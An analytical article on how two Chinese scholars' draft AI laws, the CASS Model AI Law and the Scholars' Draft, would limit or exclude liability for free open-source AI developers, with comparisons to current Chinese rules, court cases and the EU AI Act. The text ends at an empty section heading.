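# Lighter liability for free open-source AI in Chinese scholars' draft AI laws

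## Why Chinese scholars drafted AI laws, and what the law already asks of open-source developers

China has no comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, but two groups of Chinese legal scholars have each published a nonbinding draft for lawmakers to consider. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, issued the first version of its Model AI Law in August 2023 and has revised it several times. A second group, which includes the law professor Zhang Linghan, published the Scholars' Draft in March 2024. Both drafts would be more lenient toward free open-source AI, which developers release at no charge and allow others to use, change and share. The Model AI Law would still cover such AI but relieve its developers of some liability, while the Scholars' Draft would exempt it from the law entirely.

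How much either clause would help a developer depends on the developer's current legal duties. Existing Chinese rules on generative AI apply mainly to companies that run services for the public. Someone who only publishes a model has few specific duties under these rules, but can still face an ordinary lawsuit.

### How a Chinese AI law would come about

Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, rank Chinese legal instruments in four tiers. Laws passed by the National People's Congress, the national legislature, rank highest, followed by administrative regulations, the rules of individual ministries and local governments, and guidance documents. The country's main AI-specific rules are in the third tier, where the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative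 AI. A regulator can write such rules quickly. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, report that the generative AI rules took about three months from first draft to final text. A national law can take several years. But a ministry's rule ranks below the Civil Code, so releasing anyone from the duty to compensate a victim takes a national law.

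The State Council, China's cabinet, is expected to draft any AI law and submit it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that legislates between the full Congress's annual sessions. The Standing Committee typically reviews a bill three times before passing it, according to Business Standard, though it can approve one sooner.

In June 2023 the State Council's annual legislative plan listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills for submission to the Standing Committee, and the 2024 plan listed it again. The Standing Committee's own 2024 plan listed only "Projects Related to the Healthy Development of Artificial Intelligence", under preparatory deliberation. Wang and colleagues think this wording was deliberately vague, to leave lawmakers room to adapt while the technology changed. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), by the law firm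 Akin, told clients that the State Council would submit the draft that year, though the text was not public. Wang and colleagues' reading is safer, because the Standing Committee would have to pass the bill and had committed itself only to preparing.

The scholars published their drafts while the official one was still not public. The CASS team released version 1.0 on 15 August 2023, ten weeks after the State Council's first plan. Such drafts can matter in China because officials draw on outside experts when they write rules. Zou and Zhang describe CASS as an influential think tank that regularly takes part in lawmaking. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), traced the terms and requirements in China's algorithm and AI rules to academics and journalists as well as bureaucrats.

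The usual precedent for expert influence on legislation is the Personal Information Protection Law, China's 2021 data privacy statute. Wang and colleagues say experts played a substantial part in shaping it, and cite the scholar Zhou Hanhua's account of the more than fifteen years of history behind it. This suggests that academic drafters can affect what becomes law, though it may take many years. It is weaker evidence that any single clause will survive, because experts can shape a statute as a whole and still see a particular exemption dropped.

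### Open models and the kinds of liability

In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read, alter and redistribute the code. An AI model also has weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing how its makers built it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4. A fully open-source model comes with much more than the weights. For example, a university laboratory might also publish the training code and training data, under a licence that permits changes.

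Political language in China often doesn't distinguish between the two. When Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in July 2026, the phrase referred to open weights, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, but it also had a broader meaning that dates back to a 2017 development plan. That ambiguity matters more in a statute, where the definition would decide which developers escape liability.

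An example makes the legal terms easier to follow. Suppose a developer publishes a free medical model, a clinic builds an advice app on it, and a patient takes the wrong dose.

- **Tort liability** is the duty to compensate someone for harm wrongfully caused to them, here the patient's medical costs.
- **Fault liability** requires the patient to prove that the defendant was at fault, for instance that the clinic never tested the app.
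- **Presumed fault** reverses the burden, so the clinic pays unless it can prove that it took proper care.
- **Joint and several liability** lets the patient claim the whole loss from either wrongdoer. If it applied to both the developer and the clinic, the patient could pursue whichever had money.
- **An administrative fine** is a penalty that a regulator imposes and the state collects. The clinic might pay one for careless handling of patient records even if no patient sued.

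A developer freed from fines could therefore still owe compensation, and a developer freed from compensation could still face a regulator.

### Publishing weights and running a chatbot

The rules most relevant to open models are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text from AGORA, 2023), which the Cyberspace Administration and six other state bodies issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August, the day the first Model AI Law appeared. Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public in the [mainland] PRC". The article excludes companies, research institutions and others that develop or use the technology without offering a generative AI service to the mainland public.

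Article 22 of the Measures defines generative AI *technology* as models and related techniques that can generate content. It defines a *provider* as an organisation or individual that uses this technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface that other companies' software can call. Under these definitions, a laboratory that posts its weights for download has released technology, and it becomes a provider once it answers the public's prompts on its own servers or sells access through an interface. DeepSeek, for example, publishes weights and also runs an online service, and the Measures cover the service.

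This is an interpretation, since the text mentions neither weights nor open source. A regulator could argue that the words "and other means" in the definition of a provider cover downloads, but the drafting history is evidence against that reading. The April 2023 draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public, and the final version dropped "develops", as PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes. Zou and Zhang attribute the narrower scope to feedback during the consultation, which they say also reduced providers' duties, including a proposed three-month deadline for fine-tuning a model after unlawful output was discovered.

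Most of the remaining duties make sense only for a running service. A provider bears responsibility as a producer of online content and must sign agreements with its registered users (Article 9). It must label generated images and video (Article 12). If it discovers illegal output, it must stop generating it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities (Article 14). Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and an algorithm filing (Article 17). These filings are now routine. Wang and colleagues cite a count of 2,579 entries in the registers by August 2024, including 188 in the generative AI category. A developer who has only uploaded a file has no registered users, no ongoing output to stop, and no way to retrain the copies on other people's machines.

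The penalties follow the same pattern. Article 21 sets no fines and refers regulators to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, circulate criticism or order corrections, and in serious cases suspend the service. Suspension threatens a chatbot company but has little effect on model weights that thousands of people have already copied.

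The Measures may still affect open-model developers indirectly. Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models (large general models on which others build products) with lawful sources. Article 19 requires them to explain the sources of training data to inspectors on request. A company that builds its service on an open-weight model with undisclosed training data may struggle to do this, which gives it a reason to choose a better-documented model. This puts commercial pressure on the model's developer, but no regulator enforces it.

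### Changes up to late 2026

The Interim Measures are still in effect. A July 2026 client alert, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, lists them among China's AI regulations, alongside newer rules. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a general clause on AI. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the clause commits the government to improving ethical norms and monitoring risks more closely, so it gives work to the state more than to developers.

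The ethics review measures of 20 March 2026 could matter more to an open-source laboratory. According to Latham & Watkins, entities whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. Certain high-risk work also needs an expert review. In that summary, the duty depends on an entity's activities, so a laboratory that publishes models but never runs a public service could be covered.

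In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The proposal would therefore regulate the transfer of models abroad and leave out online services, which carry the duties under domestic law. ChinaTechNews reported in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) that, according to a 22 October post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use.

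None of this bans developers from publishing weights. Webster observes that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from doing so, by legal or other means, and infers from their steady releases that officials had not found the risk unacceptable. Open-source developers' current freedom therefore depends a good deal on official tolerance, which can change faster than a statute.

### What a court could still reach

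A developer outside the Interim Measures remains subject to the Civil Code. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes. Under them, ordinary fault liability under Article 1165(1) of the Code is the general rule for harm involving AI, unless existing law provides otherwise. According to Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court explained that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. The provisions are judicial policy and create no new law, but they carry considerable practical authority with lower courts.

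Under this guidance, anyone who develops, provides or uses an AI system can be responsible, depending on their conduct. Zhao reports no separate rule for open-source developers. When assessing fault, judges are to consider the system's autonomy and transparency, its potential risks, the steps taken to prevent harm, and each party's ability to foresee and control the danger. These factors can count for or against a developer of open weights. Published weights and documentation may count as transparency, and the developer has little control over how others use the model once they download it. But a claimant could argue that the developer knew it would lose control and released a risky model anyway.

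Fault is hard for claimants to prove, as a case in the Hangzhou Internet Court shows. A user asked a generative AI tool about applying to a college, received inaccurate information and sued the provider for the resulting losses. The court published the dispute as a model case on 29 December 2025, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). It declined to apply strict product liability, under which a producer can owe compensation for a defective product without being at fault, and the provider won. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* explains that the court applied the fault rule because it classified the application as a *service* under Article 2 of the Interim Measures. That reasoning may give open-source developers less protection, because a downloadable model is hard to describe as a service. It is unclear whether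 a court would call it a product, and the Supreme People's Court's default rule does not apply where existing law provides for stricter liability.

Legal scholars still argue that the law should add an exemption. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) defends fault as the general standard but argues for an exception for non-commercial, fully open-source systems, while conceding that open release may increase misuse. An open-weight model with undisclosed data, or one that its maker also sells as a service, might not qualify.

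The law is clearer for companies that build services on open models. In the leading case, users of a platform could generate images of Ultraman, a Japanese fictional hero, with LoRA models, which are small add-ons that adapt an image generator to a particular character or style. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the platform's operator argued that it had only integrated open-source models uploaded by third parties and had supplied no training data, prompts or original images. It therefore claimed the "safe harbor" that protects neutral network services from liability for what their users do. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the defence and awarded RMB 30,000 (about 4,200 US dollars).

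Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* explains why the technology's open-source origin did not help the operator. The operator had adapted the open-source model to specific uses, offered a service directly to end users, and earned money from the results, so the court expected it to understand what its service generated and to take corresponding care. On 30 December 2024, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court also held the platform liable on appeal, finding that it should have known of its users' infringing training and had not taken effective steps to prevent it.

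Running such a platform does not automatically create liability. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) contrasts the Ultraman judgment with a Shanghai ruling of 3 November 2025 over another fictional character, Medusa. The Shanghai court held the user liable and cleared the platform, which had a complaints mechanism and intellectual property clauses in its user agreements.

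## The Model AI Law: relief from liability under a general AI statute

The Model AI Law would regulate open-source developers much more heavily than the current rules do. It would apply to anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in China, even if they don't offer a public service, and it would add permits, safety duties and large fines. Its later versions would relieve free open-source developers of some of the resulting liability.

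### The drafting team and its four versions

Zhou Hui, deputy director of the Cyber and Information Law Research Office at CASS, led the team behind the draft and chaired its research project on AI ethics and regulation. Soon after version 1.0 appeared, Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists for comments, which it published as *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*. In the introduction, Graham Webster wrote that the draft's connection to any eventual law was uncertain, but that it was an early sign of how some influential policy thinkers were approaching the task. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the English translation, expected the draft to be the first step in a long and complicated process.

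The team issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a short note by the law firm Akin, describes this version as an update on safety and the division of responsibilities.

Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024 and involved many more institutions. CASS and the Internet Society of China hosted the launch with Tsinghua and other universities, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. Version 3.0 is dated 28 June 2025 and lists 30 authors, with Zhou Hui first.

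### Permits, filings and fines

*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), available in English from DigiChina, includes a permit requirement from which a developer would need relief. Developers and providers would need a permit before working on or offering any AI product or service on a "negative list." A national AI authority would draw up the list based on the products' and services' economic importance and the harm that could follow if someone attacked or misused them (Article 23).

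The permit conditions suit established organisations. The applicant must be a legal person set up in mainland China, such as a company or university, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs specialist staff, quality and security systems, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funds (Article 25). An individual programmer or an informal group of volunteers could not qualify, even if their model was safe.

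Providers of AI outside the list would file their details, including a safety self-assessment, with the government within 10 working days of launch (Article 44). They would also audit their systems at least once every two years (Article 46).

Version 2.0 narrowed the filing requirement to providers above a certain number of users, exempting smaller providers and those that only do research and development. In a collection of short essays by Chinese legal experts, 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法* ("AI Law"), Zhou Hui explained that the aim was to contain the main risks without burdening everyone else with reviews and permits.

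A user threshold is hard to apply to downloadable models because a developer can count the accounts on its own chatbot but not the people who use copies of its model on other companies' servers. The developer might instead argue that publishing weights is only research and development. That argument would be weaker if the developer also ran a service.

Article 43 of version 1.0 places further duties on developers of foundation models. They must manage security risks, set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, and publish a social responsibility report every year. They must also take measures, such as cutting off service, against other developers and providers who seriously break the law. Article 34 adds that if a problem arose during development, the developer must warn other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until the problem is resolved. A company that runs its model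 on its own servers can do all this, but a developer that has released its model's weights cannot recall the existing copies.

A developer or provider that breaches these duties and refuses to correct the violation could be fined up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases the maximum rises to RMB 50 million (about 7 million US dollars) or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the managers responsible could each be fined up to RMB 1 million (Article 61). The maximum fine for working without a required permit is 4% of revenue (Article 63). Under a literal reading of that article, a volunteer with no revenue would pay nothing, though the authority could still order the work to stop.

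These figures come from version 1.0, and later versions may set different ones. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a summary of version 3.0 by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, still describes the same basic system of licensing and registration built around a negative list.

### Version 1.0 encouraged open source but did not exempt it

Version 1.0 mentions open source only in Article 16, which is mainly about computing power. The article encourages universities, research institutions and companies to build open-source platforms and communities. The draft does not reduce the duties or liability of someone who gives AI away.

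The compensation rule in Article 66 covers researchers and developers as well as providers. If their AI infringes someone's rights and causes damage, and they have not met their duties under the law, the rule presumes that they were at fault. This is stricter than the Supreme People's Court's current default rule. It also ties compensation to the regulatory duties, so any duty that an open-weight developer cannot meet, such as withdrawing a faulty model, could help a claimant.

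Article 71 defines a provider to include anyone who offers AI services to the public, "regardless of whether it is for commercial purposes", so a developer that offers a free service would still be a provider. Someone who publishes weights without running a service might not be a provider, but would still be a developer under Article 66.

Version 1.0 contained one form of relief, open to everyone. Under Article 69, a violator would avoid administrative punishment if its compliance programme passed an evaluation. Version 2.0 used a similar idea for open source.

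### The exemption in versions 2.0 and 3.0

The exemption probably first appeared in version 2.0. Global Times reported that this version added details on open-source AI, and Akin's note on version 1.1 does not cover the subject. Zhou Hui wrote in 杨 and colleagues' collection that the chapter on legal liability should allow reduced or no liability, under certain conditions, for providers of free, open-source AI. The purpose was to give open-source innovation a more permissive policy environment.

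Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, quotes the full provision from the English text of version 3.0, where it is Article 83. Kazeeva reports that the specific open-source provisions in version 2.0 were the same except for their numbering. Article 83 has separate rules for components and for AI itself:

- People or organisations that give away "certain code modules necessary for AI development" bear no legal liability, provided that they clearly disclose what the modules do and what safety risks they carry.
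- Those that give away AI may have their liability reduced or waived. They must demonstrate that they have a compliance and governance framework that meets national standards, and that they have taken corresponding safety measures.

Both rules require the release to be free and open-source. A developer of code modules who meets the disclosure condition is exempt. Under the rule for AI, liability "may" be reduced or waived, so a court or regulator would decide whether to grant relief and how much. The developer would also have to supply the evidence.

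The relief available to the developer of an open-weight model therefore depends on whether model weights count as a code module. A free program for cleaning training data probably would. Weights look more like part of the AI itself, because version 3.0 lists them among the core elements in its definition of open-source AI. On that reading, the developer would get only the conditional relief. Kazeeva finds it unclear where the boundary between a code module and the AI itself lies, what "free and open-source" means, and how a developer's compliance relates to the size of the reduction. She suggests that translation and the text's status as an interim draft may both contribute to the uncertainty.

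It is also unclear what kinds of liability Article 83 covers. It refers to "legal liability" in general, not just compensation. In version 1.0, the chapter on legal responsibilities dealt with fines, compensation and the link to criminal prosecution. The natural reading is that Article 83 covers at least fines and compensation under the Model AI Law. It is much less clear that it would excuse a crime or a breach of another statute, such as the Personal Information Protection Law.

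In the earlier example of the clinic's advice app, the developer of the free medical model could ask for relief under Article 83 if it had followed national standards and tested the model for dangerous advice. The clinic could not ask for relief, because it did not give the AI away. If the court waived the developer's liability completely, the patient could recover only from the clinic, and would bear the loss if the clinic could not pay.

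The relief may also add less than it seems to. If the presumption of fault from version 1.0 still applied, a developer with a sound compliance framework and proper safety measures would already have good evidence that it was not at fault. Article 83 requires similar precautions, so it would help most where a developer had made a mistake despite taking them, or where a regulator was considering a fine.

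### Training data and other changes in version 3.0

Version 3.0 kept the exemption and added a definition of open-source AI in Article 90. The system and its core elements, such as its weights, must be publicly accessible under an open-source licence. Depending on its technical characteristics, it must also come with suitably disclosed training data, a full description of its parameters, or safety and compliance documents. It must be open enough for people to reuse, run locally and modify the model in practice.

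The word "or" suggests that an open-weight model could qualify without publishing its training data. The definition would then cover many commercial models that a stricter one would exclude. Kazeeva notes that critics may find the wording vague. She defends its flexibility because models differ in how open they are and precise disclosure rules would be impractical.

The other major addition, in Article 21, would let developers of open-source foundation models train on copyrighted works they had obtained legally, without asking permission or paying. Copyright holders could opt out by explicitly prohibiting such use. The article also encourages developers to offer appropriate compensation. Kazeeva thinks it leaves open whether payment is mandatory, but "encouraged" is more naturally read as voluntary.

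This rule could be worth more to a large developer than the liability exemption, because it would remove a cost from every model the developer trains. The rule also fits poorly with the new definition. If a model can count as open-source while its training data stays secret, an author who has opted out may have no way to check whether the developer complied. The quoted text also does not cover a company that trains a model under this rule, publishes the weights, and then sells access to the same model.

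In April, before the June release, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported on an updated academic proposal with a fair-use rule for training open-source foundation models and a stronger "safe harbor" limiting generative AI providers' liability for infringement. Zhou and colleagues list a safe harbour among the new features of version 3.0. The safe harbour covers generative AI services in general, so a company with a closed model could also benefit.

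The draft also supports open-source developers financially and administratively. It would encourage government bodies and state-owned enterprises to buy open-source AI that meets national standards (Article 25), and it would let developers deduct extra research costs from their taxes (Article 26). The AI authority would write compliance guidelines specifically for open-source developers (Article 68). These could matter a great deal for the exemption, since small developers would otherwise have to work out for themselves what counts as an adequate compliance framework.

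### Should free release be a defence?

Chinese scholars disagree about whether open source needs its own defence. In the 2024 article *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* ("Updating the Law on AI Product Liability"), the legal scholar Zheng Zhifeng argues for applying strict product liability broadly. Zheng says a product need not be a physical object and that even information generated by AI could be one, but concludes that open source does not need a separate defence. Yet CSET's 2024 translation of the Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, lists Zheng as a co-author of that more generous proposal.

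Zheng would instead adapt defences that are available to every producer. One applies when a defect arose only after release, and Zheng wants it to take account of AI systems that update or keep learning. Another covers risks nobody could have discovered at the time. Zheng would limit this defence according to the system's level of risk, and might require producers to keep monitoring their products.

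The defence for later defects could already help many open-source developers. If someone retrains a safe model to give dangerous advice, the original developer can argue that the defect came later. This defence fails if the model gave dangerous advice from the start. A special open-source defence would make the most difference in that case, even though the developer would then deserve the least sympathy.

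In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Bryan Choi argues that liability should not depend on openness at all. He therefore thinks that critics of open-source AI miss the point when they argue, as they often do, about whether a model is open enough to deserve the name. He traces the idea of special treatment to charitable immunity, a discredited legal theory that protected charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. Under ordinary tort principles, a charity that serves spoiled food is not excused because the meal was free. Choi's argument does not depend on Chinese law, but it applies to any statute that treats a developer's generosity as a reason to deny a victim compensation.

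The best argument for an exemption is that providers of open-source models have little control over what others do with them. Han Xuzhi, deputy head of the institute that published the Scholars' Draft, makes this argument in 杨 and colleagues' collection and warns that extra duties would damage the open-source ecosystem and the wider AI industry. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) likewise finds that developers face legal risk because they cannot predict later uses.

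Lack of payment makes this problem worse. A company that sells software can include the cost of insurance in its price and refuse risky customers, but a volunteer charges nothing and often doesn't know who the users are. An insurer would also struggle to set a premium for a model that anyone can modify and use for any purpose. Some volunteers would sensibly stop publishing if they faced unlimited risk with no income.

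*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) also warns that liability could discourage contributions, but it proposes letting contributors change or revoke their licences after release, which would give them some control over later uses. This could help with businesses that obey licence terms, but a fraudster is unlikely to stop using a model because its licence has changed.

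The argument from control applies only to what happens after release. A developer cannot supervise a clinic that downloads its model, but before release it has full control over the training data, the testing, the documentation, and whether to publish at all. A fault rule can hold it responsible for those decisions without making it answer for everything others do with the model later.

Not all free models come from volunteers. Kazeeva notes that companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models partly to commercialise them faster and gain global recognition. These companies have income and legal staff, and can buy insurance or test more thoroughly before release, so the reasons for protecting an unpaid programmer mostly don't apply to them.

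Article 83 partly answers Choi's objection, because developers must take safety measures to get relief, not just release their AI for free. But its conditions favour the wrong developers. A large company probably has a compliance department that can document its work against national standards, but a student who improves a model and posts it online for free probably does not, and so could remain fully liable. The exemption for code modules would protect that student only for publishing tools, although the argument about unpaid developers applies equally to the model.

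## The Scholars' Draft: leaving free open-source AI outside the law

The Scholars' Draft would be more lenient toward the student who posts an improved model online for free. Under Article 95, the law "shall not apply" to several matters, including "free and open-source AI". The student would have no duties under the law and would not need a compliance framework to avoid liability under it. But a large company that gives away its most powerful model would apparently get the same treatment.

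### The seven drafters

CSET names the members of the drafting group and their institutions:

- Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law
- Yang Jianjun, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute
- Zhao Jingwu, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, East China University of Political Science and Law
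- Zheng Zhifeng, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

The group presented its draft in Beijing on 16 March 2024, days after the European Parliament voted to adopt the EU's AI Act. Global Times reported that the drafters had all worked on legislation before, and that Zhang was one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Cheng told the newspaper that the EU had chosen comprehensive and strict regulation, while the Chinese draft focused on a limited class of important systems.

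### Support for open source, and liability for harm

Article 19 commits the state to supporting open-source platforms, communities and projects, and encourages companies to publish source code and hardware designs. It also encourages open-source participants to allocate responsibility by agreement, which in practice usually means a licence. A licence can settle whether a developer or the company using its model pays when something goes wrong, but it can't bind a patient or fraud victim who never accepted it. The draft's liability chapter determines what developers owe such people.

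Under Article 85, the provider of an ordinary AI product or service must compensate people it harms if it has failed to meet its obligations under the law. For critical AI the draft presumes fault. Article 50 defines critical AI as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use
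- other cases set by law.

The clinic's advice app from the earlier example would probably be critical AI because bad advice could kill a patient. The clinic would then have to prove it had taken proper care. Article 41 also requires developers and providers to check for security flaws in the open-source frameworks they rely on, so the clinic could not just assume a free component was safe.

A laboratory that publishes a large model could face the same presumption. Article 94 defines a provider as any person or organisation that provides AI products or services, whether or not they charge for them or offer them to the public. This definition is wider than the one in the Interim Measures and could include someone who only uploads weights. Developers and providers of critical AI would also have to set up a specialised security body (Article 52) and assess their systems' risks at least once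 a year (Article 54). The maximum fine for serious violations would be RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover (Article 82). Any company with a large open model would therefore benefit from an exemption from these rules.

### Article 90 and other people's misuse

Under Article 90, if a product built on a foundation model breaks the law and infringes someone's rights, the people who developed, provided or used it are liable. The provider of the foundation model is jointly and severally liable with them if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to take the necessary measures, and harm resulted. This joint liability does not apply if the foundation model is open-source.

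The usual justification for the exemption is that open-source developers have little control over how others use their models. But Article 90 makes developers liable only if they fail to take necessary measures, so a developer who could do nothing would not be liable even without the exemption. The exemption therefore matters most when an open-source developer could have acted, for example by refusing further technical support to a company it knew was running scams.

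In 杨 and colleagues' collection of essays, Cheng Ying argues that Chinese legislation tends to put liability on service providers even though their technical control is weak, and recommends exempting open-source models from legal liability. Neither Cheng's recommendation nor Article 90 is limited to models that are free of charge.

The exemption has limits. The provider of a paid open model would keep its safety duties and could still be liable under Article 85 for its own failings. Article 90 also requires the developer of a foundation model to sign an agreement or standard contract with those who build on it, covering permitted uses, risks and legal liability. The open-source exception is in the previous paragraph of the article and does not clearly extend to this requirement. A standard licence might satisfy this duty, although many open-source licences do not restrict use.

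### How Articles 90 and 95 fit together

If Article 95 puts free open-source models outside the law, Article 90 cannot apply to them, and its exception would matter only for open-source models that are not free. Such models are possible because, as Kazeeva notes, the two main organisations that define free and open-source software allow people to sell it. A company could charge for a copy of its weights and still let buyers modify and redistribute them.

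The overlap would also make sense if the drafters meant Article 95 only for small projects and Article 90 for open foundation models, whether or not developers charge for them. Developers of large free models would then keep their safety duties. But Article 95 contains no such limit, so a court would have to add one.

A simpler possible explanation is that the drafters wrote the same policy into two articles without working out how they interact. Han Xuzhi's essay in 杨 and colleagues' collection suggests this. It says the law should exclude the provision of free open-source AI, and that open-source models should "accordingly" be exempt from foundation-model liability, but it does not mention paid open models.

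The essay also describes a narrower exclusion than the one in the draft. Article 95 refers to free and open-source *AI*, but Han would exclude the *act of providing* it, arguing that law can regulate only human conduct, not technology. On Han's account, the clinic would still be subject to the law for its paid app, even though the app runs on free software. A company that gave away its model's weights and also sold access to the model would be outside the law for the downloads but subject to it for the paid service. This result is sensible, but it rests more on Han's explanation than on the draft's text.

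In discussing scientific research, which Article 95 also excludes, Han says the law should cover development whenever the resulting product reaches third parties or the public. A model that anyone can download reaches the public, so Han's account, taken literally, would have the law regulate the training of a free model but not its release. Han probably didn't intend this, given the essay's concern for the open-source ecosystem.

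### What counts as free and open-source?

The draft defines neither "free" nor "open-source". For "free", the drafters' essays use the Chinese word *mianfei* (免费), which means "without charge" rather than "free to modify". It is still unclear whether a model counts as free if individuals can use it without charge but large companies must pay, or if it is free to download but serves to advertise a paid service. The draft also does not specify whether publishing a model's weights is enough to make it open-source, or whether the developer must also release its code and training data.

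These gaps matter more because the exclusion has no limit based on size or risk. On its face, it covers free foundation models that would otherwise be critical AI under Article 50. It also covers free general AI, which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that is useful in many fields. Article 77 would require developers of general AI to make it safe through "value alignment and other technical means", assess its safety regularly and report the results to the authorities. A developer could apparently avoid these duties by releasing the system as free open-source AI.

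It is unclear whether the drafters wanted this result. In 杨 and colleagues' collection, Zhang Linghan recommends the open-source exclusion and the critical AI rules in the same sentence, without saying which should take priority. Zhang also writes that people who build on foundation models, including open-source ones, should bear legal liability, while the models' providers should have an appropriate duty of care. That duty would have no clear source if the law did not apply to the provider.

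In 2025, Zhang published an article in *Science* with Zhou Hui, who led the Model AI Law, and others. According to Kazeeva's summary, it lists "presumptive regulatory exemptions for open-source AI, including frontier AI models" among the pillars of China's approach. This suggests that Zhang does not think a model's size should disqualify it from an exemption, though the article concerns Chinese policy in general and does not establish what Article 95 means. A presumptive exemption would also normally let the authorities make exceptions for dangerous models, a power Article 95 does not give them.

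### What developers would lose by being outside the law

A developer outside the law would avoid its obligations but also lose its benefits. Article 24 would let AI developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided that the use differs from the material's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. They would have to identify the source prominently. A company with a closed model could rely on this rule, but a developer of free open-source AI might not be able to. Version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, by contrast, reserves its rule on free training for open-source developers.

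Article 93 would let regulators reduce or waive penalties for organisations with effective compliance systems that cooperate and correct their mistakes. It could also reduce criminal penalties for developers and providers who admit guilt. Developers outside the law would not need relief from its fines, but they could miss out on a lighter criminal sentence.

Read literally, Article 95 would even deny free open-source projects the benefits of Article 19, which exists to support open source. The drafters can hardly have wanted that, so a court might decide that Article 95 removes only duties and liability, though "shall not apply" is a strange way to say this.

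The exclusion would also leave every other law in force, including the Civil Code, the data protection rules and the criminal law.

### The narrower exception in the EU

The EU's AI Act starts from a similar exclusion but restricts it heavily. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except in three situations:

- The system is high-risk, as many systems used in hiring, education or medical devices are.
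- It falls under Article 5, which bans certain practices.
- It falls under Article 50, which requires transparency about certain systems. A free voice-cloning tool, for example, would still have to mark its output as artificial.

Europe has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to Kazeeva, developers of open-source models do not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. They must still summarise their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Models that pose a "systemic risk" do not qualify for the exemption, so it could exclude the largest models, which would benefit most from the Scholars' Draft.

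Kazeeva thinks the EU exemption has very limited practical value, because a truly open project would publish most of the information that developers may withhold. She also criticises the Act for not defining open-source AI clearly. The Act still gives developers more guidance than the Scholars' Draft does. To qualify, a general-purpose model's licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Act's explanatory recitals, components offered for a price "or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the exemption.

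Researchers may also have less protection in Europe. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) points out that a free download can still count as placing AI on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. It argues that the Act's research exception covers in-house work but can lapse when researchers publish their models, as major AI conferences encourage them to do. The Scholars' Draft would avoid much of this problem because a university could rely on the research exclusion while it developed a model and on the open-source exclusion once it gave the model away.

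The EU amended its Act in July 2026, mostly to simplify it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type, but did not roll back anything already in force. Developers of high-risk open-source systems therefore have more time to comply, but the limits on the exemption for open general-purpose models already applied, so they should still stand. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Abreu Advogados, reports that two new prohibitions under Article 5 apply from 2 December 2026. These cover open-source systems too, because the exemption does not extend to Article 5.

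### A worked example: voice-cloning fraud

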